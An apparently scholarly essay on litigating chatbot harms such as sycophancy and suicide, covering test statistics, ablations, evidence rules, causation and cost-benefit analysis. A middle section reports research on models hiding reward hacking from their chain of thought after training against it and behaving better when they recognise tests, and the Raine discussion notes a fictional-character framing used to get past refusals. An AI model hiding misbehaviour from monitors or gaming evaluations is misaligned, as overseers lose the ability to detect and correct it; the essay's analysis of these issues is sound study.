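p ≈ 3/n

A chatbot that gets through 1,000 test conversations without a failure could still fail in as many as 3 conversations per 1,000. If people had 10 million such conversations in a year, the test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. A company that tells a jury its model passed its safety tests should therefore have to say how many tests it ran.

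Detecting a difference between two models takes many more conversations. If p₀ and p₁ are the rates of harm under the chosen design and the alternative, the number needed for each model is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If the chosen design causes harm in 1 in 1,000 conversations and the alternative in 1 in 2,000, n is about 47,000.

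Smaller studies can easily mislead. If the alternative halves the risk from 1 per 1,000, an expert who tests each model on 10,000 conversations should expect about ten failures from the original and five from the alternative. But a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time if the two models were equally dangerous. Scientists would not call the result statistically significant. A civil plaintiff only has to show that his claim is more likely true than not, so the result could still help him alongside other evidence, such as an experiment on smaller models. The company would be wrong to present the same result as proof that the alternative made no difference.

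The expert needs far fewer conversations if she tests only the kind in which the danger arises. Suppose 1% of all conversations involve someone with a delusion about medicine, and the chosen design handles 10% of these badly while the alternative handles 5% badly. The rates across all conversations are the same as before, 1 and 0.5 per 1,000, but about 430 conversations of this kind per model are enough to detect the difference. To apply the result to the whole product, she has to assume that the 1% figure is right and that neither model does harm in other conversations.

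Large tests also need automated grading, and small grading errors can hide a large difference. If a grader caught every dangerous reply but also flagged 1% of harmless ones, then in 47,000 conversations per model it would flag about 517 replies from the original and 493 from the alternative. Only 47 and 24 of those, respectively, would be dangerous. The alternative would produce about half as many dangerous replies but only about 5% fewer flags, so somebody has to read the flagged replies to find the real difference.

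Repeating the same conversation adds less information than running a new one, because the results will resemble one another. If the expert produced the 47,000 conversations by running 470 scripts 100 times each, and results from the same script have a correlation of only 0.05, she should divide her total by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. That leaves the equivalent of about 7,900 independent conversations.

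### When an alternative only looks safer

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally produced a misleading safety gain. The run penalized the model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

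Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

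In Google's comparison run, the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, and the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

A plaintiff could make a similar mistake by proposing to penalise a chatbot whenever its reasoning mentions what the user wants to hear. The retrained model might stop mentioning this but still agree with people about their tablets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers who train on the signal they use to catch misbehaviour teach the model to evade that signal. An expert should therefore judge the chatbot's answers, and use at least some tests that were not used in its training.

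Penalising reasoning may not always do this much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI also graded some models' reasoning by accident and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. (CoT, or chain of thought, means written reasoning.) It also notes that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of three models to grading in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood warns that such accidents can make a model's deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. A lawyer who relies on a model's reasoning to explain its behaviour should find out whether the company trained on that reasoning.

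Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI has observed an increase in what it calls metagaming, where a model reasons about the feedback or oversight it is under. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

Suppose two models would each mishandle 5% of real conversations with delusional users, but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the original recognises 60% of tests, it will fail 2% of all tests. If the alternative recognises 80%, it will fail 1%. The alternative would be no safer for real users such as the man with the tablets, even though it appears twice as safe in testing. An expert can reduce this problem by testing with real conversations, with identifying details removed, and by checking whether the results match the model's behaviour in ordinary use. An ablation doesn't solve it, because changing the training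 can also change how well a model recognises tests.

### Getting the company's records

The company has almost all of the best evidence. Before trial, American courts let each side demand relevant documents and data from the other through a process called discovery, within reasonable limits on the burden. The man's lawyer would want the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the training code and data, the reward models, the weight and range of each signal, the test results for abandoned candidates, and the messages in which staff explained their choices. The lawyer should also ask the company early to preserve its checkpoints, since it may otherwise delete old ones to save space.

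The company will object that a checkpoint is a valuable trade secret and that the training data contain other people's conversations. A judge can restrict who sees such material, but a checkpoint is of little use to an expert who lacks the computers to train it. It would be more practical for the company to run the ablation under a plan that both sides' experts have agreed on, or for the plaintiff's expert to supervise the run on the company's machines. The company may resist because discovery mostly concerns existing evidence, and the ablation would create a new model. Refusing would be risky in California, where the company may need the results to meet its own burden of proof.

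Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts infer more from how an AI system visibly operates. For example, courts would treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This could help a plaintiff with few internal records show that a company was careless, but it would not show whether a different training process would have worked.

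### What an expert may tell the jury

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal court. The side calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, her knowledge will help the jurors, she has enough facts or data, her methods are reliable, and her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The current wording took effect in December 2023 after six years of work, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), written by the rule-making committee's reporter. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), many courts had left jurors to weigh these requirements, when the judge should have decided first whether jurors could hear the testimony.

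An ablation on the company's own checkpoint, with several seeds and a plan fixed in advance, should satisfy the rule. A replication on small models is more vulnerable, because the company can argue that even if the experiment was sound, the expert has no reliable basis for applying its results to a much larger commercial model. She can answer this objection better if she has tested several model sizes. California's state courts have their own rules on experts, but they also exclude speculative opinions.

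An expert who uses an AI model to grade thousands of conversations must also be ready to defend the grader. The committee says Rule 702 already applies to AI output that a testifying expert uses to reach her conclusion. She would need to compare the grader's decisions with those of human reviewers, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with their own grader.

The committee has also drafted a Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert, but in May 2026 it held the draft back for more study. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) puts the rule more than three years away at the earliest. Officials are moving closer to shelving the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

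The delay probably matters little for a retrained chatbot's replies. A lawyer would show jurors those replies to demonstrate how the product behaves, much as he might show a film of a crash test, not to prove that what the chatbot wrote about heart tablets is true. Jurors would still need an expert to explain how engineers trained the model and whether the replies were typical.

### Whether later fixes count

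Companies often improve a chatbot soon after someone has been hurt, but *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect in a product's design. The official notes give two reasons. The first is that a fix is not really an admission that the old design was bad, because the world "gets wiser as it gets older" without having been foolish before. The second, more important reason is that companies might hesitate to make their products safer if every improvement helped the people suing them.

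The rule lets a judge admit evidence of a later fix for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes its feasibility. The notes cite a 1961 case in which an appeals court approved the use of Boeing's later changes to an alternator shaft to show that a safer design was feasible. A company can keep such evidence out by conceding feasibility, but it then gives up an argument it may badly want to make. It might try to concede that it could have trained the safer model and dispute only whether that model would have been as useful. The judge would have to decide whether this was still a dispute about feasibility.

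The timing of an injury matters when a product changes every few weeks. Since 1997, the wording of Rule 407 has made clear that it excludes only evidence of changes made after the injury. Minnesota has a similar rule, and comments published by the Minnesota Legislature cite a case that allowed evidence of design changes made after the customer bought the product but before the accident. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update in April 2025. In federal court, Rule 407 would stop Michael Lines, who was injured in March, from using that rollback as evidence of a defect, but it would not stop Alice Carrier's mother, because Carrier died in July.

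The same 1997 amendment expressly applied the rule to product defects. In *Alone and Out of Excuses*, Stephenson writes that most federal appeals courts had already been reading the rule that way, and criticises the Tenth Circuit for refusing to do so.

California has taken a different approach since its Supreme Court decided *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in an International Harvester Scout that plunged into a canyon. He blamed metal fatigue in its aluminium gear box, and the jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to malleable iron, a stronger material, three years after the accident. The court upheld his $700,000 verdict. California's evidence code excludes later precautions as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", but the court held that a strict liability claim requires neither. It thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer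 to leave a product dangerous, and risk innumerable further lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement from one jury.

Justice William Clark dissented. He argued that manufacturers change their products for many reasons, including cost and sales, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes to each new model. Jurors who hear about only one change, he said, may give it far too much weight.

Both arguments apply to chatbots. OpenAI is very unlikely to leave a dangerous behaviour in a product with hundreds of millions of users just to win one case, which supports the majority's argument. But a chatbot update can combine many changes, some unrelated to safety, so a newer model's better behaviour is weak evidence of the flaw the plaintiff alleges. A judge following Ault could address Clark's concern by requiring an expert to connect the update to the proposed alternative. Few other states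 still follow California's approach.

Ault could also help plaintiffs introduce evidence of other incidents. The court approved testimony about two other accidents involving Scout gear boxes made of the same aluminium, because the experts concentrated on the physical similarities between the three gear boxes. Every user of a given ChatGPT version gets the same parameters, so a plaintiff could argue that other people's conversations with that version are evidence of the same defect. OpenAI would reply that the conversations themselves were too different.

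Rule 407 may not cover an ablation that a company ran after an injury, because the rule does not define "measure" and an ablation is arguably a study, not a fix. A plaintiff could therefore ask to use the results even if he cannot mention the update that followed. Companies also fix chatbots without knowing that a particular person has been hurt. Boyko and Vacca's *Who Knew?* examines this situation for products and accidents generally. The rule's wording makes no exception for such fixes, although the policy of encouraging repairs seems weaker there, because a company that doesn't know about an injury has no reason to fear that a repair will help the injured person's lawyer.

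Texas largely follows the federal rule, but Texas Rule of Evidence 407 also makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove the defect. This could matter for OpenAI's public accounts of sycophancy. A plaintiff would have to persuade the judge that a blog post counts as notice to a purchaser, and that OpenAI was describing a defect and not merely a disappointing update.

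The difference between the federal rule and Ault could affect the two suits over the August 2025 deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. Two months after the deaths, OpenAI updated GPT-5 and reported that it responded much better to signs of psychosis and mania. If that update is relevant to the version Soelberg used, his mother's estate can offer it in state court as evidence that the earlier design was defective. In federal court, Soelberg's estate could use the update only for another purpose, such as proving feasibility if OpenAI disputes that a safer design was feasible.

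## Linking the training choice to the injury

An ablation can show that one way of training makes a model endorse delusions more often than another. But the man with the heart tablets has to show that the equal weighting changed how a single conversation ended. He must prove that the weighting made the chatbot more likely to agree with people, that this tendency produced the reply praising his suspicion, and that the reply contributed to his decision to stop taking the tablets. Even if the chatbot is dangerously agreeable in general, his claim fails if a better-trained model would have given him the same answer. It also fails if he had already thrown his tablets away before he read the reply.

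### But-for cause, substantial factor and tortious aspect

Courts usually start with but-for cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's wrong. California judges ask jurors whether the wrong was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites the state supreme court's 1991 decision in Mitchell v. Gonzales for this test. The state's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Judges can also tell jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so jurors usually still have to consider but-for cause.

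A plaintiff must also show that the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, a requirement that Ramakrishnan, following other scholars, calls tortious-aspect causation. Suppose an unlicensed motorist is driving carefully when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and she hits him. Her driving injured him, but her lack of a licence did not. Similarly, the chatbot's reply may have put the man in intensive care even if the 50/50 weighting did not. He would largely avoid this problem under the consumer expectations test.

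### Replaying the conversation

A chatbot can reply differently to the same conversation, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next word and the software usually picks at random among the more likely ones. An expert can therefore sample many replies from both the released model and the counterfactual model, which is the one that the proposed training would have produced. She gives each model the man's real conversation, up to the message just before the harmful reply. Graders who don't know which model wrote which reply then count those that endorse the poisoning theory.

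Suppose 20% of the released model's replies do so, and 5% of the counterfactual model's. If h₀ and h₁ are the two rates, the share of the released model's harmful replies that the alternative would have avoided is at least

(h₀ − h₁) / h₀

which here is 15/20, or 75%. To see why this is a minimum, imagine the same moment happening 100 times. The released model gives a harmful reply on 20 of those occasions and the alternative on 5. If all 5 fall among the 20, the alternative avoids 15 of them. If some fall elsewhere, it avoids more than 15, though it also causes harm on occasions when the released model would not have. Nobody can watch both models answer on the same occasion, so the replay gives only the minimum.

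| Harmful replies, released model | Harmful replies, alternative | Minimum share due to the training choice | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 75% | Yes |
| 20% | 12% | 40% | Not on this evidence alone |
| 60% | 40% | 33% | Not on this evidence alone |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 75% | Yes |

The probability that the training choice caused the injury exceeds 50% only if the released model's rate is more than double the alternative's. Courts have used this threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995, a federal appeals court applying California law required evidence that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

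The man's lawyer might argue for a more favorable number in the second row. If the alternative gives a harmful reply only 12% of the time, he could say, there was an 88% chance that it would have answered safely. But the released model would also have answered safely 80% of the time if asked again. Most of that 88% therefore comes from asking a second time, and the man is not suing over bad luck with the first reply.

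Risk-utility analysis depends on the difference between the two rates of harm, while causation in a single case depends on their ratio. In the third row, moving from 60% to 40% prevents 20 harmful replies in every 100 such conversations, more than in any other row, but the probability that the design caused a given user's injury may be as low as a third. A design could therefore be much worse than the alternative without any injured user being able to prove, from the replay alone, that it caused his injury.

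Sampling takes little compute, so the expert has little excuse for a small replay. With 100 replies from each model, the 95% confidence interval around the 75% figure runs from about 36% to 90%. With 1,000 from each, it runs from about 66% to 81%. These intervals cover only the randomness of the replies, so she would also need several training runs of each model, for the same reasons as in an ablation.

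The calculation assumes that she has recreated the original conditions: the model version, the system prompt, whatever the memory feature had stored, the filters and the randomness setting. She also needs the whole conversation, because ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long ones. If she replays only the last few messages, she could miss the failure or blame the reward for a failure caused by the conversation's length.

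### If the user had answered differently

The replay holds the conversation fixed up to one point, but a differently trained chatbot would have written different replies from the start, and the man would have responded differently to them. The replay also gives the alternative model pages of agreement presented as its own earlier replies. Models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so a replay that starts late in the conversation will probably understate the difference between the two models.

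Small differences between models can build up over a conversation. Suppose the man stops his tablets only if the chatbot sides with him at four points in a row, and the released model sides with him 60% of the time at each point and the alternative 40%. Replaying any one point gives a minimum probability of 33% that the training choice made the difference. The released model sides with him at all four points in 13% of conversations and the alternative in 2.6%, which raises the minimum to 80%.

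That assumes one sensible answer would have stopped him, and a determined user can have the opposite effect. Suppose the man would have asked up to ten times, stopping once the model agreed, and that the two models agree at rates of 20% and 5%. The released model would have agreed at some point in 89% of cases and the alternative in 40%, which lowers the minimum from 75% to 55%. If he would have asked up to twenty times, the minimum drops to 35%.

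Both patterns are plausible in Raine. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT once responded to Adam's question about suicide with crisis resources, then answered it after he wrote that he was building a character. OpenAI could argue that he would have got around a stricter model too. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself had offered to help with such questions if they were for a piece of writing. If so, a model trained not to make that offer might never have shown him how to get around its refusals.

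An expert can have another language model play the user and run the whole conversation from the first message. The result will depend heavily on how stubborn she makes the simulated user, so she should report results for several levels of stubbornness and compare those levels with how the real person behaved when the chatbot pushed back. If the chat history is long, she also has to choose where to start. The Raine complaint describes thousands of chats and alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Those messages would be reasonable starting points, since neither side's lawyers picked them.

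### From the reply to the injury

Jurors need evidence about the man to decide what he would have done with a better answer, because no experiment on a model can show that. Such evidence includes whether he had followed his doctor's advice before, what he told his wife that evening, and how soon after the reply he stopped taking the tablets.

Suppose the jurors think it 60% likely that he would have kept taking them if the chatbot had urged him to ring another doctor. If this is independent of the replay's 75%, the chance that the weighting caused his injury is at least 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. Each step is more likely than not, but the minimum for both together is below half. Jurors don't usually multiply like this. A judge asks them whether the defect was a substantial factor, and they answer on all the evidence. But a defence expert would certainly do the multiplication for them, and the plaintiff's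 lawyer should be ready to explain that 45% is a minimum, not an estimate.

The same conversations can also lead to more than one injury, each with its own chain of causation. When Judge Seeborg let the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death go ahead, he wrote that the cause of Suzanne Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with the cause of her son's suicide, as The Answer San Diego reports. An expert would count replies that fed Soelberg's suspicions about his mother in her case, but replies that encouraged him to harm himself in his own. The two counts could differ considerably.

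### What the dates rule out in Raine

A change in training cannot affect replies that came before it, so dates can rule out some theories of causation. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025. OpenAI began rolling out its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 April, so that update cannot explain his death, although people often mention the two together. Earlier training choices might explain it. OpenAI wrote that May that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch, and most of them presumably reached users while Adam was alive.

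His parents do blame two changes to OpenAI's self-harm rules, from May 2024 and 12 February 2025, and these need the same check. According to their complaint, ChatGPT was giving Adam information about suicide methods by January 2025. The February change cannot have caused those replies, though it could have affected the ones in March and April. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, after the May change, so his own chats offer little from before that change to compare with the later replies.

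The parents point out that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. This fits their account, but it could also mean that the boy's illness was getting worse for other reasons. A better test would be to send the same messages to the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI was running just before and just after 12 February.

Some direct evidence links ChatGPT's training to the behavior the parents complain of. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* relays a New York Times report in which a member of OpenAI's safety team said that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT to keep talking to users who mention suicide while directing them to helplines, because users find being cut off jarring. This strongly supports the link, but it does not show whether the behavior produced the worst replies, since a model can stay in a conversation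 without giving dangerous information.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine complaint on 25 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said he had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and they had ignored him.

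The parents' own complaint supports the point about Adam's history, since it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history doesn't defeat the claim, because a substantial factor need not be the only one, and defendants are generally liable even if the person they injured was already vulnerable. But the history does make it harder to show that he would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently. His parents can reply that he had survived those earlier years, and that ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from leaving a sign for his family to find.

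The 100 referrals are weaker evidence than they sound, because what matters is what else ChatGPT wrote. The complaint describes replies that gave detailed information and only sometimes mentioned crisis resources. The parents' count, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times, has the same weakness, because offering a helpline also means mentioning suicide. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selected chats. A replay would need all the transcripts, which OpenAI gave the court under seal. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

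OpenAI's second defense is misuse. In its answer, OpenAI argues that, if anything can be called a cause, Adam's harm resulted "directly and proximately" from his misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT (Booth, 2025, in *USA*, an extract from a Guardian report). It adds that its terms of use forbade asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

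Misuse helps a manufacturer mainly when nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should handle self-harm, so it plainly foresaw that users would bring the subject up. It has a better argument about users who disguise what they want, but even then a California jury would normally reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault rather than reject the claim. The terms of use are a weaker defense still, because California's supreme court decided in the 1960s that a seller cannot contract out of strict liability for injuries, and minors can usually disown their contracts. The clause about sources of truth would suit the case of the man with the tablets much better than Adam's. It hardly fits Adam's case, because his parents' main complaint is not that ChatGPT told him something false.

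### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's negligence and the death, but hospitals and jails can be liable for failing to protect people in their care. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court also allowed liability where the defendant's negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped, the defendant was generally not liable. The court allowed liability more readily where the defendant had meant to cause serious distress.

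This could be a real obstacle for the Raines. OpenAI could argue that Adam was in control because he planned ahead and discussed his plans, although a psychiatrist might well disagree. OpenAI could also cite a 1988 decision in which California's supreme court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. The parents would answer that the counsellors only failed to prevent a death, whereas ChatGPT allegedly helped cause one. It is unsettled how far these negligence rules apply to a strict product liability claim against a chatbot's maker.

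The parents' best argument is that suicide was the danger the safer design was meant to prevent. It would be odd to hold that a defective safeguard against suicide can never cause one. Ramakrishnan cites a similar Restatement rule for crimes, under which a criminal act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is part of what makes the defendant's conduct negligent. That rule bears more directly on Suzanne Adams's death, since her son's act was a crime. The man with the tablets has none of these difficulties because he was trying to protect himself.

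### Does opacity defeat proof?

According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks that tortious-aspect causation will defeat many claims against AI developers. Suppose a model's advice injures someone, and the plaintiff proves that the developer was negligent in not testing the model more. The plaintiff must still prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have held the model back or added a safeguard. That may be impossible, because nobody can trace the causal chain through so opaque a system. Weil proposes strict liability for harm that the model causes, so that the plaintiff would not have to link the injury to any particular failing.

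Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would exclude a class of deserving plaintiffs. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, it is hard to prove that the injured person would have read and obeyed the warning. Many courts therefore apply a heeding presumption, which lets the plaintiff reach the jury on fairly weak evidence that he would have. A court could extend this presumption to the man with the tablets and presume that he would have rung another doctor if the chatbot had urged him to.

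His other main example is Zuchowicz v. United States (1998). A naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, jurors may find that the act caused it. Giving an approval signal too much weight is closely analogous to prescribing too high a dose. Under Calabresi's reasoning, a man whose replay came out at 20% against 12% could probably still get his case to a jury, because the weighting made this kind of reply more likely and he received one.

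California's supreme court went further in Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970). A father and his young son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign required in place of one, and the court made the owners prove that their failure had not caused the deaths. Ramakrishnan concludes that a plaintiff with strong evidence of wrongdoing can expect some leeway on causation, partly because jurors normally decide both questions in a single verdict.

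Weil's argument is strongest for his own example, further testing, because jurors have to guess what managers would have done with the results and cannot find out by experimenting on the model. The argument is much weaker for a training objective, because an expert can compare two models' replies without understanding how either works inside. Opacity is then less of an obstacle than getting access to the company's checkpoint.

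According to the Restatement passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, courts are especially lenient when the plaintiff has done everything "reasonably possible" to gather evidence. A plaintiff who could have asked for a replay and didn't may therefore get less help than one whose request the company refused. A company that deleted the checkpoint after learning of the injury would have trouble complaining that the evidence of causation was thin.

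## Weighing risks against benefits in a worked example

A plaintiff who proves that a training choice caused his injury can still lose under the risk-utility test, because jurors must also consider how the safer design would have affected everyone else. In the case brought by Adam Raine's parents, jurors would compare the deaths that a stricter self-harm threshold would prevent with the useful answers other people would lose. The numbers in this comparison are invented unless a source is named.

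### Ten deaths against 20 million answers

Suppose people at risk of suicide have 10 million conversations with a chatbot each year. With the company's present threshold, 2 in every million of these conversations lead to a death. A stricter threshold would reduce that to 1 in every million, preventing 10 deaths a year.

Economists price such a change using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people would pay $130 each, on average, to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, 100,000 of them would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The figure does not measure what a particular person's life is worth. At $13 million each, preventing 10 deaths is worth $130 million.

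Retraining and testing the model costs $20 million. The chatbot also handles 1 billion harmless conversations a year, and the stricter threshold makes it refuse an extra 2% of them, so users lose 20 million answers. If v is the average value of a lost answer to the person who wanted it, the stricter threshold is the better design when

$130 million > $20 million + 20 million × v

or, in other words, when v is below $5.50.

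Most answers are probably worth less than that, because people can usually find the information elsewhere. A user who values her time at $30 an hour loses $1 if she spends two minutes finding it on another website. If that loss is typical, the stricter threshold has a net benefit of $90 million.

### Which input decides the result

Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters.

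| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Break-even value of a lost answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $13 million | $10 million to $16 million | $4.00 to $7.00 |
| Retraining and testing | $20 million | $50 million to $5 million | $4.00 to $6.25 |
| Extra refusals | 2% | 10% to 0.2% | $1.10 to $55 |
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 1 to 20 | Below zero to $12 |

If a lost answer costs $1, only the number of deaths prevented can reverse the result within these ranges. The stricter threshold's benefits exceed its costs if it prevents four deaths a year, but not if it prevents three. Extra refusals nearly reverse the result at 10%, but the value of a statistical life and the cost of retraining make little difference.

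The input that decides the result is also the hardest to measure. By the usual sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 23.5 million at-risk conversations with each version to detect a fall from 2 deaths per million to 1. Even if such an experiment were ethical, it would take nearly five years of this chatbot's at-risk conversations.

An expert can count dangerous replies more easily than deaths. Suppose dangerous replies fall from 2% of at-risk conversations to 1%, which is 100,000 fewer a year. If 1 dangerous reply in 10,000 leads to a death, the change prevents 10 deaths a year. If the rate is 1 in 50,000, it prevents only 2, and the company's threshold was better. Experiments on a model can't determine which rate is right, so the parties would probably end up arguing over psychiatrists' evidence.

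Real estimates of deaths can change this much. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) examines faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars. GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million. Using GM's count of 13 deaths and an official value of $9.1 million per life, Viscusi puts the benefit of a recall at $118 million, only slightly more than its cost. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's settlements had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the benefit to $455 million.

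### Using published figures

The U.S. Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). Using this figure raises the break-even value of a lost answer from $5.50 to $6.10.

OpenAI's published figures imply that about 1.35 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If each person has one such conversation a week, there are about 70 million a year. At the invented death rates, a stricter threshold would prevent 70 deaths a year, a benefit of $994 million.

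A fair comparison also has to include ChatGPT's harmless conversations. With 900 million weekly users, there are at least 47 billion of these a year. If the stricter threshold made ChatGPT refuse an extra 2% of them, users would lose 940 million answers. The break-even value would then fall to $1.04 per lost answer, so the two designs would be almost equal if each lost answer were worth $1.

A 2% increase across every subject is hard to believe, however, because requests for recipes or computer code rarely touch on self-harm. If ChatGPT refused an extra 0.1% instead, the break-even value would be about $21. The stricter threshold would then be clearly better, but only if the invented death rates were roughly right. OpenAI's figures can't confirm those rates because they cover how many people are at risk, not how many die because of a reply.

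### Removing a thumbs-up signal

Removing a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings would change a great many answers slightly, whereas a stricter threshold takes whole answers away from some users. Suppose the change costs $5 million and prevents three deaths a year, a benefit of $42.6 million at the official value. The remaining $37.6 million is about 0.4 cents for each of 10 billion conversations, so the change is worthwhile if the average conversation loses less value than that.

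The average conversation might not lose any value, so this standard may be easier to meet than it looks. Someone who hears that her business plan is weak may enjoy the conversation less and still be better off. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o also suggests that users would lose little. Experts in such a case would probably argue more about whether users lost anything than about how much they lost.

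The benefits of removing the signal are also uncertain. They include preventing nonfatal injuries, such as the one that put the heart tablet patient in intensive care, which the calculation leaves out. But if most of a model's sycophancy comes from earlier training, as recent experiments on small models suggest, removing the signal might prevent very few injuries of any kind.

### Whose benefits count

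The nurse's loss of an answer about doses clearly counts as a lost benefit, but the company's lost revenue is more doubtful. If v already covers the answer's full value to the nurse, including what she would have paid for it, adding the company's lost sales would count part of that value twice. A refusal that stops someone from getting instructions for suicide is not a lost benefit, so an expert should leave it out of the 20 million.

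Adam's age, 16, raises another difficulty. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that included a test calculation valuing the life of anyone under 18 at about $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the commission said that the higher value rested on only four survey-based studies, none of them about product safety, and that the value assigned to a person's life would halve when they turned 18.

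If all ten people saved had been under 18, using the $26 million figure would have raised the break-even value of a lost answer to $12. But if a lost answer is worth $1, the stricter threshold's benefits exceed its costs even without that figure. The Commission also noted that it can give children special attention without doubling the value it assigns to their lives. A chatbot company could do the same by setting a stricter threshold for users it believes are minors.

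### Harms that move to other people

So far the calculation treats every wrongful refusal as an inconvenience, but some could be much worse. A father might ask how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler who has just swallowed some. A suicidal woman might take a refusal as proof that nobody wants to help her. If 1 in 2 million of the extra refusals led to a death, the stricter threshold would cause 10 deaths a year, as many as it prevented.

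Jurors may find these people hard to imagine. Viscusi quotes an opinion by Judge Frank Easterbrook about a passenger hurt when someone pressed an escalator's stop button. Jurors could see her injury, Easterbrook wrote, but the people who would be hurt if stop buttons were harder to find and use were "invisible". A chatbot company has the same problem when it defends a permissive threshold. It could make the risk more concrete by testing both models on urgent but innocent questions and showing jurors the replies.

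### Can convenience outweigh a death?

Under the company's permissive threshold, ten more people die each year so that 20 million others can avoid a small nuisance. Many people would reject that trade however many users were spared the nuisance. They would say that adding up the nuisances is a mistake, because no single user loses anything comparable to a life.

Defenders of the calculation reply that people make similar trades for themselves. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, observes that millions of people buy cars with antilock brakes and side airbags, but few care enough about safety to buy a tank-like Hummer. Someone who chooses a slightly less safe car to save money accepts a small risk of death, and when millions of people do this, some of them die.

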